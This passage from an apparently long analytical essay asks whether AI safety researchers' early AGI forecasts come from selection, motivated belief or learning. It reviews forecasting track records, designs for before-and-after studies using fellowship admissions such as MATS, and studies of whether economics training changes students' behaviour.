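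A reader of Sempere's essay objected that the field was already quite old, and that ten times as much effort on one side matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument instead of the tenth. This is a reasonable point about the number of arguments, but it applies less well to timelines, where both sides often accept the same considerations and disagree about their weight. Weighing them takes long, dull work, such as estimating how much a ten-point gain on a coding test shortens the wait for AI that can run a software project. Only a few capable people, including Ege Erdil of Mechanize, develop the case for later timelines for a living or close to it.

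AI has also made a good deal of fast progress since 2023, and this evidence does not depend on who stayed in the debate. An engineer who left because progress seemed slow would now have to explain it.

### How much to defer

What an official should do with the field's 2038 depends on how the 12 years arose.

If the entrants differ from other informed people only by chance, the remedy is to reweight the forecasts. AI Impacts says that sorting people into groups by optimism creates no bias in itself. Bias arises when some groups supply far more of the predictions than their size warrants. Of the surveys AI Impacts had collected, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. If half of the answers in a survey come from the safety field, the average will be 2044. Weighting each group by its real size brings the average back to 2050, since the field is a tiny part of the informed population. The official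 should still count the field's members, but give each the same weight as any other informed person.

To correct for motivated belief, the official should move the field's forecast later by however much jobs in the field shift it. If the shift is two years, 2038 becomes 2040, and if it is ten, 2048. Adding this correction to reweighting would be a mistake, because an official who has gone back to the wider group's forecast of 2050 has already removed nearly all of the field's influence.

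When opinions have spread through socialisation, the official should ask how many people reached their date independently. The average of 140 independent estimates, with the same 18-year spread as before, has a typical error of about a year and a half. If those 140 people took their dates from five colleagues, the typical error is about eight years, even if all 140 closely agree.

If the field has learned something, the official should move most of the way to 2038, and ideally ask to see the evidence. Asking for the evidence is also the safest course when nobody knows which explanation is right, because the quality of the evidence doesn't depend on who holds it. AI Impacts adds that selection biases personal judgements more than forecasts that come from an explicit procedure others can check. For example, an official can change one assumption in a published model and see how far the date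 moves, although selection can still affect which models people build.

Examining the arguments directly is slow, though, and may not settle much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt by people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk to find out why they disagreed. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and neither moved much towards the other. They identified questions that would be answered fairly soon and might narrow the gap, but the institute expected one of the best to narrow it by only about one point. They disagreed much less about the very long run. The sceptics' median probability that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%.

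That study was about danger, and people may find it easier to agree about dates. Still, an official with a few weeks should not expect to succeed where both groups failed. It might be more useful to pay several people, chosen at random from everyone competent, to spend a year building the best case for a late date, so that the case does not depend on who already cared enough to make it.

### Forecasts that have come due

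Reweighting brings the official back to the wider group's forecast of 2050, which helps only if that forecast is accurate. Nobody can check it yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can now be checked, and most of the wider groups expected slower progress than occurred.

A 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts gave it 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%.

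The experts were more accurate on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons. Accuracy on short-term questions was not correlated with any particular view of long-term risk.

An earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2023, superforecasters on one platform underestimated progress on AI tests more than the other groups did. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved.

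The pattern continued in April and May 2026, when LEAP's panelists forecast how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length here means the time a human expert takes to do the task. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

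Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so. In a December 2024 survey, for example, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a real possibility, and chose which forecasts to review, so a sceptic might have picked a less flattering set. But Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow, including a 7% chance of that mathematical result by the end of 2027.

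The leaders of AI companies erred the other way, predicting progress too early. Todd thinks they were only slightly off, and that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. That verdict is more generous than it sounds, because a threefold delay adds one year to a six-month forecast but ten years to a five-year one.

People who forecast very early dates have also graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the scenario they had helped to write, in which AI goes from automating all coding to far exceeding human abilities during 2027. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in. The scenario was therefore too fast, but its error was smaller than the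 errors LEAP's panelists made in the opposite direction on several questions.

All of this is evidence against treating 2050 as the neutral date that a sensible outsider should fall back on. It is less informative about selection, because the groups being compared differ in many ways besides their timelines.

### Early and late forecasters on the same questions

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, whom the organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were good on most of the tests but poor on some of AI's wider effects.

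| Question for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
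| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

People who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Across the five tests, the early group's mean accuracy score was −0.014 and the later group's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI found that chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

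In the second history, forecasters give early dates because they understand AI progress better, so they should have done better here. The figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.17 on the difference, so the early group's true advantage is unlikely to be more than about 0.1. This is some evidence against the second history.

This is not strong evidence, because the "later" group's forecasts were not very late. Nine-tenths of all respondents expected these machines by 2040, so at most about 40 people can have given a date close to the wider group's 2050. Everyone had also chosen to fill in a long survey about AI, so both groups probably had plenty of whatever knowledge or bias draws people to the subject.

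People can also agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who differ largely over how much such tests show about how far AI is from AGI. Even if both forecast the scores accurately, that would not settle their disagreement. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, which is what most forecasters expected.

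A deeper problem is that nearly all these questions depend on the general pace of AI. When AI moves fast, people who predict early dates do well on most of them at once, whether from knowledge or luck, and in a slow period the same people would do badly. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which Open Philanthropy (2023) cites, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast. Counting dozens of correct answers since then as separate successes would exaggerate the evidence of forecasting skill.

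Forecasts are a better test of knowledge when AI moved fast on some questions and slowly on others, because a tendency to expect fast progress helps with only some of them. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. They did particularly well on cybersecurity, where AI beat the typical forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than most people expected. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress in software and machine learning research. This looks more like knowledge combined with a tendency to expect fast progress than the tendency alone. But these were the staff who had agreed to be named, and colleagues who stayed anonymous may have done worse.

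## How following people before and after entry would separate the explanations

To find out whether joining the safety field changes people's forecasts, researchers have to ask for their timelines before they join and again afterwards. A comparison group of similar people who don't join must answer the same questions on the same dates.

Suppose that before anyone enters, the future entrants name the year *E* on average and the comparison group names the year *C*. The gap between them is *C* − *E*. By the later survey, the entrants' average has moved *e* years earlier and the comparison group's has moved *c* years earlier. The new gap is (*C* − *c*) − (*E* − *e*), which is the same as (*C* − *E*) + (*e* − *c*). In words:

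gap after entry = gap before entry + (entrants' change − comparison group's change)

The part in brackets is an estimate of the entry effect. Whatever caused the gap before entry, the job did not.

Two hypothetical cases show why the earlier survey matters. In both, entrants expect AGI in 2032 at the later survey, while the comparison group expects it in 2047.

| | Selection world | Entry world |
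|---|---|---|
| Entrants, before and after | 2036, then 2032 | 2049, then 2032 |
| Comparison group, before and after | 2050, then 2047 | 2050, then 2047 |
| Gap before entry | 14 years | 1 year |
| Entrants' change minus comparison group's | 4 − 3 = 1 year | 17 − 3 = 14 years |
| Gap after entry | 15 years | 15 years |

In the selection world, 14 years of the 15-year gap between the groups existed before anyone entered the field, whereas in the entry world those 14 years arose afterwards. Someone who saw only the later survey could not tell the two worlds apart.

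### What the comparison group stands in for

The equation is always true, but the part in brackets equals the entry effect only if the entrants, had they stayed out, would have changed their forecasts by the same three years as everyone else. Economists call this assumption parallel trends and the method difference-in-differences.

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, worked out what the parallel trends assumption requires. If researchers know nothing about how people choose to enter, the assumption is safe only when everyone's forecast would have shifted by exactly the same amount without entry, which nobody would expect of AGI timelines. If people choose based on what they knew and believed beforehand, a weaker condition is enough, namely that differences between people don't predictably shrink or grow on their own. For example, if someone's date is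 14 years earlier than average today, the best guess should be that it will still be 14 years earlier at the next survey.

The parallel trends condition matters here because, under self-selection, people's forecasts help determine who enters. Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, simulated situations of this kind and concluded that parallel trends is typically not credible in them. The exception is a random walk, in which every change is permanent and nobody can predict the next one. So if self-selection is strong, a simple before-and-after comparison may give a wrong estimate of how much entry itself changed people's forecasts.

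### People who have just changed their minds

Suppose a programmer named Tomas tells an annual survey in January that he expects AGI in 2050. In March he tries a new AI system that finishes a week of his work in an afternoon, and he changes his estimate to 2035. He applies for safety jobs in April, starts one in September, and still says 2035 the following January. The survey records a 15-year change between the January before he joined the field and the January after, even though he changed his estimate months before he started the job.

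If many entrants are like Tomas, researchers who take only one early measurement will mistake self-selection for an effect of entry. They can avoid this by asking people for their timelines every two or three months and recording when each person applied, received an offer and started. They can also look for programmers whose estimates moved from 2050 to 2035 in the same spring but who did not apply. If those programmers still say 2035 in January, the job probably had nothing to do with Tomas's change.

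### Motives older than the first survey

Taking the first measurement just before people start work would solve the problem with Tomas, but it would miss motivated belief that formed earlier, as it did in the student who wanted an important career before she had one.

Studies of this type usually assume "no anticipation". Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that, taken literally, this means only that the future does not affect the past. Most researchers instead mean that a *decision* to do something has no effect before the thing itself begins. That is doubtful for careers, because a person who has settled on safety work may begin to read and argue like a safety researcher long before the job starts. It would therefore be better to count entry from the decision, or even from when the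 person first hoped for such a job.

*From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) weakens the assumption by allowing early effects, but limits each to a fraction of the eventual effect. That fraction shrinks exponentially the further back one looks. Suppose that entering the field eventually moves forecasts by eight years and that the limit halves with each year before entry. At most four years of the shift could have appeared one year before entry, and at most one year of it three years before, so a survey that began three years ahead would miss little.

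This may describe people who are looking forward to a specific job. But an ambition to matter could go back to childhood, and there is no reason for its influence to fade at a predictable time.

A better remedy is to start surveying students in their first year, before most of them have chosen a field, and to ask in each survey which careers they hope for and when they expect AGI. If students usually start hoping for safety work before their timelines shorten, that favours motivated belief, while the reverse order favours selection. Neither order would be proof, since one persuasive book could change both a student's career hopes and their timeline.

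### Entering at a passing low

People's forecasts also fluctuate, and some people may enter the field when theirs are unusually early. Labour economists call a similar pattern Ashenfelter's dip. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (Zhang, 2026) explains that workers often join a training programme just after their earnings have fallen. If the fall was temporary, their earnings would have recovered anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the recovery to the programme.

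For timelines, the error is in the opposite direction. Someone who normally expects AGI in 2048 might say 2038 after an alarming month of news, apply for a safety job and drift back towards 2048 over the next year. The drift makes the job's effect look smaller than it is, and can even make the job seem to have lengthened the person's timeline. If the job also made their forecast four years earlier, the survey might record only a move from 2038 to 2044.

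Temporary lows are plausible because people overreact to weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths and asked how likely each of two possibilities was. People treated very weak clues as about twice as strong as they were and reacted too little to strong ones. The researchers found the same pattern in more than five million sports bets and in the prices of stock-market options. Months before an option expired, prices moved back and forth more than the news justified.

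An AGI forecast covers a period of years, and most weeks bring only weak evidence about AGI. But if someone has underreacted to strong evidence, their forecast may keep moving in the same direction instead of drifting back.

A single survey before entry cannot show whether someone's timeline is temporarily shorter than usual. Suppose two people say 2038 the month before they apply. One has said 2038 for three years, and the other usually says 2048. The survey would not distinguish them, but if neither took a job in the field, the first would probably stay at 2038 and the second would probably return to 2048.

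Zhang's remedy is to match each entrant with people outside the field whose recent answer and long record of earlier answers are both similar. Temporary swings largely cancel out over a long record, so people with similar records are likely to have similar lasting outlooks. This requires many measurements, starting well before anyone applied.

The size of the error depends on how far apart the groups were before entry. In the simple case that Ghanem and colleagues analyse, the error is that gap multiplied by the share of it that would have faded anyway. If a tenth would have faded between surveys, the estimate in the selection world, where the gap was 14 years, would miss 1.4 years of the entry effect, and the true effect would be 2.4 years instead of one. In the entry world, where the gap was one year, the estimate would miss only about five weeks.

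### News, dropouts and people who say "never"

News can change the two groups' forecasts by different amounts even if entry has no effect. Suppose most entrants are programmers and most of the comparison group are biologists. AI becomes much better at writing software, so the programmers shorten their timelines by five years and the biologists by one. The study would report an entry effect of four years, although programmers who stayed out of the field shortened their timelines by just as much as those who joined.

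Matching people on occupation and how much they use AI would help. So would comparing this year's entrants with next year's, who probably resemble them more closely than people who never enter the field. However, next year's entrants may already be changing their minds in anticipation.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends checking whether the groups moved in parallel before entry, and testing how much the result depends on the assumption that they would have continued to do so without it. Suppose the groups' changes had differed by up to two years over an equally long period before anyone entered. If the same could happen again, the 14-year effect in the entry world could be anywhere from 12 to 16 years. In the selection world, the one-year effect could be anywhere from lengthening timelines by one year to shortening them by three, so the study could not show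 whether entry had shortened timelines.

People also stop answering surveys. MATS is a fellowship in which newcomers spend ten to twelve weeks on safety research with experienced mentors. It received 123 replies to a survey of former fellows in 2025, and warns in its analysis that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

If the entrants with late dates are the ones who stop replying, the average moves earlier even though nobody has changed their mind, as happened in the team of ten that lost its three members with late dates.

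Comparing only people who answered both surveys removes that error, but the comparison is still biased if people stop replying because they changed their minds. For example, someone who came to expect AGI in 2060 might leave the field in embarrassment and ignore the second survey. Researchers should therefore pay people to reply, keep those who leave the field in the entrant group, and calculate how the result would change if the missing people's timelines had shifted much more than everyone else's.

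Answers of "never" can also make the average misleading. Suppose three people answer 2035, 2045 and "never", and a researcher averages the two dates to get 2040. A year later, the third person expects AGI in 2070. The average moves back ten years to 2050, although the only person who changed their mind now thinks AGI is more likely.

### Why a probability is easier to analyse than a date

Researchers can avoid that problem by asking for the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed year, such as 2035. People who think it will never come can answer 0%, and every answer goes into the average.

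A median date can also exaggerate small changes of opinion. Suppose that someone gives AGI a 49% chance by 2050 and a 51% chance by 2080, with the probability rising evenly in between. Their median is 2065. If they add two percentage points to their probability for every date, the median jumps to before 2050, and if they subtract two points, it jumps to after 2080. In either case, their probability for 2035 moves by only two points.

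Probabilities also come closer than median dates to meeting Ghanem and colleagues' condition, because a reasonable person's probability should not drift predictably, while their median date may. If they expected to give a higher probability next year, they would raise it now.

One predictable change remains, because every year that passes without AGI leaves less time for it to arrive by 2035. Suppose that one person's median is about 2033 and another's is about 2050, and that each thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year if it hasn't already. With nine years to go, the first gives a 61% probability of AGI by 2035 and the second gives 23%. After an uneventful year, these fall to 57% and 21%. If the entrants are like the first person and the comparison group is like the second, the entrants' probability would fall by two points more through the passage of time alone, and the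 analysis has to allow for this.

The choice between dates and probabilities can create or remove an apparent entry effect. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) showed in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that groups can move in parallel on one scale but not on another. Suppose good news about AI makes everyone's median three years earlier, with no entry effect. The probability for 2035 then rises from 46% to 59% for someone who had named 2036, but only from 23% to 26% for someone who had named 2050. Both medians moved by the same number of years, but the probability rose ten percentage points more for the person with the earlier date.

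Parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if entry was close to random, if forecasts outside the field are not changing, or if the first condition holds for some of the population and the second for the rest. Without random entry, researchers should choose their scale in advance and explain why the groups ought to move in parallel on it. They could also ask for probabilities for several years, such as 2030, 2035 and 2050, and check whether the result holds for each.

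Whatever the scale, the questions need exactly the same wording for both groups every time, because a change in wording alone could create or erase the whole gap in either hypothetical scenario.

### Telling learning from bias

Suppose a study overcomes all these difficulties and finds that entering the field adds 12 percentage points to the probability people assign to AGI by 2035. Motivated belief, socialisation and learning on the job could all have contributed to the increase.

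Researchers could test for learning by asking both groups to forecast things that will be known within a year, such as test scores, the revenue of AI companies or how many firms have replaced staff with AI. If the work supplies real evidence, entrants' accuracy should improve more than the comparison group's. The questions must include some on which progress turns out to be slow. Even then, better short-range accuracy would support learning as an explanation but would not account for all 12 points.

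Augenblick and colleagues describe a test that does not require waiting for any outcome. As a rational person learns, the movement in their beliefs should equal the fall in their uncertainty, on average. They measure movement by summing the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty by multiplying the probability by one minus itself. Someone who goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again has moved by 0.27, but their uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24.

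One person's record proves little, since conflicting evidence can move even a rational person's beliefs back and forth. If the beliefs of hundreds of entrants moved far more than their uncertainty fell, they would seem to be reacting to noise. But major AI news reaches all of them at once, so hundreds of people may amount to only a few independent trials.

Paying people for accurate forecasts can show whether they say what they believe. A study could offer a random half of each group a reward for accurate forecasts about the next year. If entrants offered the reward forecast slower progress than entrants who weren't, some of the second group are probably repeating what people in the field say. But a sincere bias can survive such rewards, as it did among the debaters. Forecasts of AGI itself are also hard to reward, because the answer may take decades and some entrants expect money to be worthless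 by then.

The most direct test is to choose half of the comparison group, who are outside the field, at random and show them what entrants see at work, such as the results of tests on unreleased models. If their probability rose by eight points more than the other half's, evidence could account for about eight of the 12 points of entry effect. The other four could come from motives, colleagues and whatever they weren't shown.

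The briefing must contain evidence, not a summary by people who already expect AGI soon, because otherwise the eight points would include the effect of one side's persuasion. People who doubt that AGI is near should help choose the material. The test could also understate learning, because a few hours of reading may teach less than a year of work.

The same facts are also unlikely to lead everyone to the same date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely. If the briefed group's forecasts hardly change, the evidence might be weak, or it might persuade only people who already share the field's assumptions.

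Socialisation should also depend on whom a person works with. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 40 of the 108 people who accepted places on its summer 2026 programme went to the mentor or team they had put first. Most of the others went to one lower on their list or not on it, so fellows' preferences did not entirely determine whom they worked with. If the timelines of fellows who had listed the same preferences moved in different directions, each towards their own mentor's, that would be evidence of socialisation.

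### Applicants who only just missed a place

Studies can avoid many of these difficulties by comparing people who equally wanted to enter and differ mainly in whether they got in. Fellowships have records of such people. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) asked whether training programmes in AI safety advance people's careers. She checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. She proposed comparing applicants just above the cut-off for admission with those just below it, arguing that their relative ranking is close to random.

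MATS's summer 2026 programme gives an idea of how many people a study could follow before and after entry. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 reached the final stage. Mentors listed 189 of them as candidates they would take. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

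Those 63 are the natural comparison group because they had passed every test that the 126 had passed, and mentors wanted them too. Selection for ability is also imprecise, so the last person to receive an offer may easily be no better than the first person who did not. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier rounds.

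Near-equal ability does not guarantee equal beliefs. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely each ranking matched a reference list. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors listed 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The score did not measure beliefs about timelines, but it probably correlated with other beliefs about AI. The link between score and being listed was a little weaker among applicants for empirical research who had reached the final stage, which is a reason to use the waiting list rather than all 2,077 people without offers.

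There is also no single cut-off, because each mentor or team ranks its own candidates. An analyst would have to compare the last person each one accepted with the first it turned down, then combine these pairs.

Thomas-Walters suggested that programmes could do her study on past applicants, whose careers are often visible online. That would not work for timelines, because nobody can look up when a rejected applicant in 2024 thought AGI would arrive. Someone would have to ask every applicant before the programme announced its decisions. If the question were on the application form, some applicants would give whatever date they thought the mentors wanted, so an outside researcher should ask it separately and promise not to show mentors the answers.

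### Lotteries and planned delays

A lottery would be better still. If a mentor has one place and cannot choose between two candidates, a coin flip can decide. Nothing about the candidates, including their beliefs and motives, would then affect which of them got in, so over many such pairs the winners and losers would be alike on average. This would keep recent changes of mind, passing lows and news that affects different types of people differently from biasing the comparison. Dropout could still bias it, because losers have less reason to answer a survey.

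A commenter on Thomas-Walters's article suggested randomising one round of MATS admissions. A member of MATS's staff objected that mentors volunteer their time and will work only with people they choose, that results take 6 to 18 months, and that every round matters because AGI is probably a few years away. The last reason depends on the belief that such a study would examine, though someone who holds that belief can hardly be expected to act against it.

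The other two objections are weaker for a study of timelines. Mentors would never get a fellow they didn't want if the lottery only chose between candidates they rated equally. Researchers could ask about timelines on the last day of the programme, without waiting to see how people's careers turn out, although they would want to ask again later.

Some commenters thought it unfair to let chance decide something so important to a young person's career. One replied that the ranking of the best candidates is mostly noise anyway, and suggested giving the losers a certificate as proof that they had been good enough but unlucky.

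A programme that can eventually admit everyone can instead randomise when people start. It draws lots to decide who starts in June and who starts in January, then compares the two groups in December, when only the June group has taken part. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) shows that this is equivalent to an ordinary experiment with a measurement taken beforehand, if the timing is random and people do not change in anticipation of starting.

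The weak point of this comparison is that the January group know they will soon be safety researchers. If they have already started to forecast an earlier date, the comparison will understate the effect of entering the field. MATS's waiting list is different because most people on such a list may never get a place, and they were not assigned to it at random.

### What 120 people per group could detect

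Suppose that a study compares 120 people who entered with 120 similar people who did not, and asks each of them before and after for the probability of AGI by 2035. People's answers change by different amounts, and suppose that the standard deviation of those changes is 20 percentage points in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two average changes is

20 × √(1/120 + 1/120) ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

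A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). With a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, that is about 7 percentage points.

The size of this shift in years depends on people's initial forecasts. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived, a 7-point rise in the probability of AGI by 2035 moves a median forecast of 2036 about two years earlier and one of 2050 between six and seven years earlier. So the study could just about detect the two-year shift that the experiments with debaters suggest, provided that the applicants already had short timelines. For people whose initial median is 2050, a two-year shift raises the 2035 probability by less than 2 points, which the study would almost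 certainly miss.

MATS's summer round, with 108 people who accepted and 63 on the waiting list, would fall short of 120 per group. Even if everyone replied, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 9 points. Combining two or three rounds would fix this, as would combining several fellowships, which Thomas-Walters recommends. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so an effect of 3.5 points would require 480 per group.

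A study of this size that found no difference would not prove that entry has no effect. With 120 people per group and an estimate of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +5 points.

### Applicants who get in another way

Some rejected applicants enter the field anyway. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors listed 15.2% of the returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Other rejected applicants find jobs or different fellowships. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of the alumni who answered a MATS survey would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have found another way into the field.

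If analysts grouped applicants who entered the field without an offer with the other entrants, they would bring self-selection back, because those applicants would be the most determined. They should keep comparing everyone with an offer against everyone without one, and then adjust for how much the offer changed entry. Suppose that a year later 90% of those with offers and 40% of those without work in the field. The offer then changed whether 50% of applicants entered. If it raised the average probability that applicants give to short timelines by 5 points, entering must have raised that probability by about 10 points for the people whose entry depended on the offer.

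This calculation assumes that the offer affects forecasts only through entry, but being rejected might also change them. Someone who has just failed to get into AI safety has a motive to decide that AGI is far off and the work was never urgent. If rejected applicants moved their forecasts to later dates for this reason, the study would overestimate the effect of entering. Following a third group who never applied would help to reveal this, because they would have no rejection to rationalize.

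Designs that use admissions also leave the gap before entry largely unexplained. Every applicant has already chosen to apply, so a perfect lottery could show no effect of entry even if winners and losers both expected AGI 15 years sooner than most informed people did. To find out how applicants came to differ from everyone else, researchers would have to follow a much wider group, starting before any of them thought of applying. If 1.4% eventually entered, as in the invented pool of 10,000, researchers would need to start with about 8,600 people to get 120 entrants.

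## What studies of other professions found

Researchers have studied whether several other professions attract people with a certain outlook or create it. The longest debate is about economics. In a 1981 experiment by Marwell and Ames, people divided money between a private account and a shared one that benefited the whole group. Economics graduate students put 20% of their money into the shared account, while the other participants put in 49%. This difference may exist because studying economics makes people selfish or because selfish people choose to study it.

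### Cooperation and honesty at Cornell

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, argued that training was at least partly responsible. They had students play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player won $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player won $3 and the other won nothing. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

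In 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. Adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game reduced the difference to about 17 percentage points. The difference almost disappeared when players could promise each other to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promises.

To look for an effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared students in their first two years with students in their last two. These are the defection rates in the versions without promises:

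| | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Difference | 20.0 points | 29.8 points |

Older students cooperated more than younger ones, except in economics, where the two groups cooperated about equally. That fits the idea that economics courses hold back a change that other students go through. But two-thirds of the final difference between economics students and others was already there in the first two years. The older and younger students were also different people, so the other ten points could come from a change in who was studying each subject. If the most cooperative economics students switched to another subject after a year or two, the table would look much the same.

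Frank and colleagues surveyed the same students in September and again in December, in two introductory microeconomics classes and an astronomy class. They asked how likely the students would be to report a billing error in their own favour and to return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers became less honest most often in the class whose teacher stressed the prisoner's dilemma, followed by the other economics class and then the astronomy class.

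This was a proper before-and-after comparison, but it covered one term and relied on what students said they would do in imaginary situations. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out that an economics class might make people more willing to admit selfish motives without changing how they act. Timeline surveys could have the same problem if people feel freer to name an early date once they work in AI safety.

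Frank and colleagues called their evidence on the effect of economics training "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that economists behave differently. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) doubted even that difference, because people may not behave in life as they do in games and questionnaires. They dropped envelopes of money in classrooms, and more were returned from the economics classes, although nobody knew who had picked them up. In *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) replied that the burden of proof was on the doubters, because economics teaches people to expect selfishness, and people who expect others to defect nearly always defect too.

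### Donations by 28,586 students in Zurich

Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, studied students' real donation decisions, including those made before their first lecture. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich decide on their registration form whether to give about $4 to a loan fund for needy students and about $3 to a fund for foreign students. The data covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. Students of economics and business gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

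New students make their first decision before attending any classes, and 68.0% of those in economics and business gave, compared with 72.8% of the others. So nearly five points of the seven-point difference existed before the university had taught them any economics.

The difference was much wider, at about 14 points, among students in the main stage of their degree, which begins after roughly two years. Studying economics could have caused this, but so could selection, because students have to pass an exam to reach the main stage and many fail. If those who pass are less generous to begin with, the average falls even if no student becomes less generous. Frey and Meier therefore compared each student's decisions with that student's earlier ones, and found no significant effect of additional semesters of economics.

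Most of the original difference came from people who went on to specialise in business. Before they specialised, 61% of them gave, compared with 73% of those who later chose economics. If learning economic theory made people selfish, the economics group should have shown the largest effect, since they studied the most theory.

The result for selection is firmer than the result for training. To measure the effect of training, the study compared students with their earlier selves, which can use only the quarter of students who changed their decision at least once. The published estimate also has a wide margin of error. For a student who would otherwise give half the time, it is consistent with eight semesters of economics lowering the chance of giving to 34% or raising it to 57%. Frey and Meier showed that the difference began before the courses, but they could not rule out that the courses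 added to it.

The studies' conclusions also depended on the comparison group. Entering the main stage lowered giving by 7.5 points among business students and by 8.0 among veterinary students, relative to students in the arts faculty. Business training therefore seems to make students less generous if they are compared only with arts students, but the drop was about the same in veterinary medicine. A study of AI timelines that compared the safety field with only one other profession could go wrong in the same way.

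### Students who took economics but did not stay

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, repeated the exercise at the University of Washington and got different answers for different groups of students. When students registered online each quarter, they could give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. The data, reported in Bauman's *The Dismal Education* (2011), covered 8,743 students between 1999 and 2002. About 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

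Bauman and Rose also knew when each student had taken economics classes. The classes had no significant effect on later giving by economics majors, but they reduced later giving by students who majored in something else. Bauman suggested that the other students had suffered a "loss of innocence", while the majors had either lost theirs in high school or never had any. The high school explanation has some support from Zurich, where students from schools with an economic orientation were 3.9 points less likely to give. But selection could explain that too, since families and pupils choose such schools.

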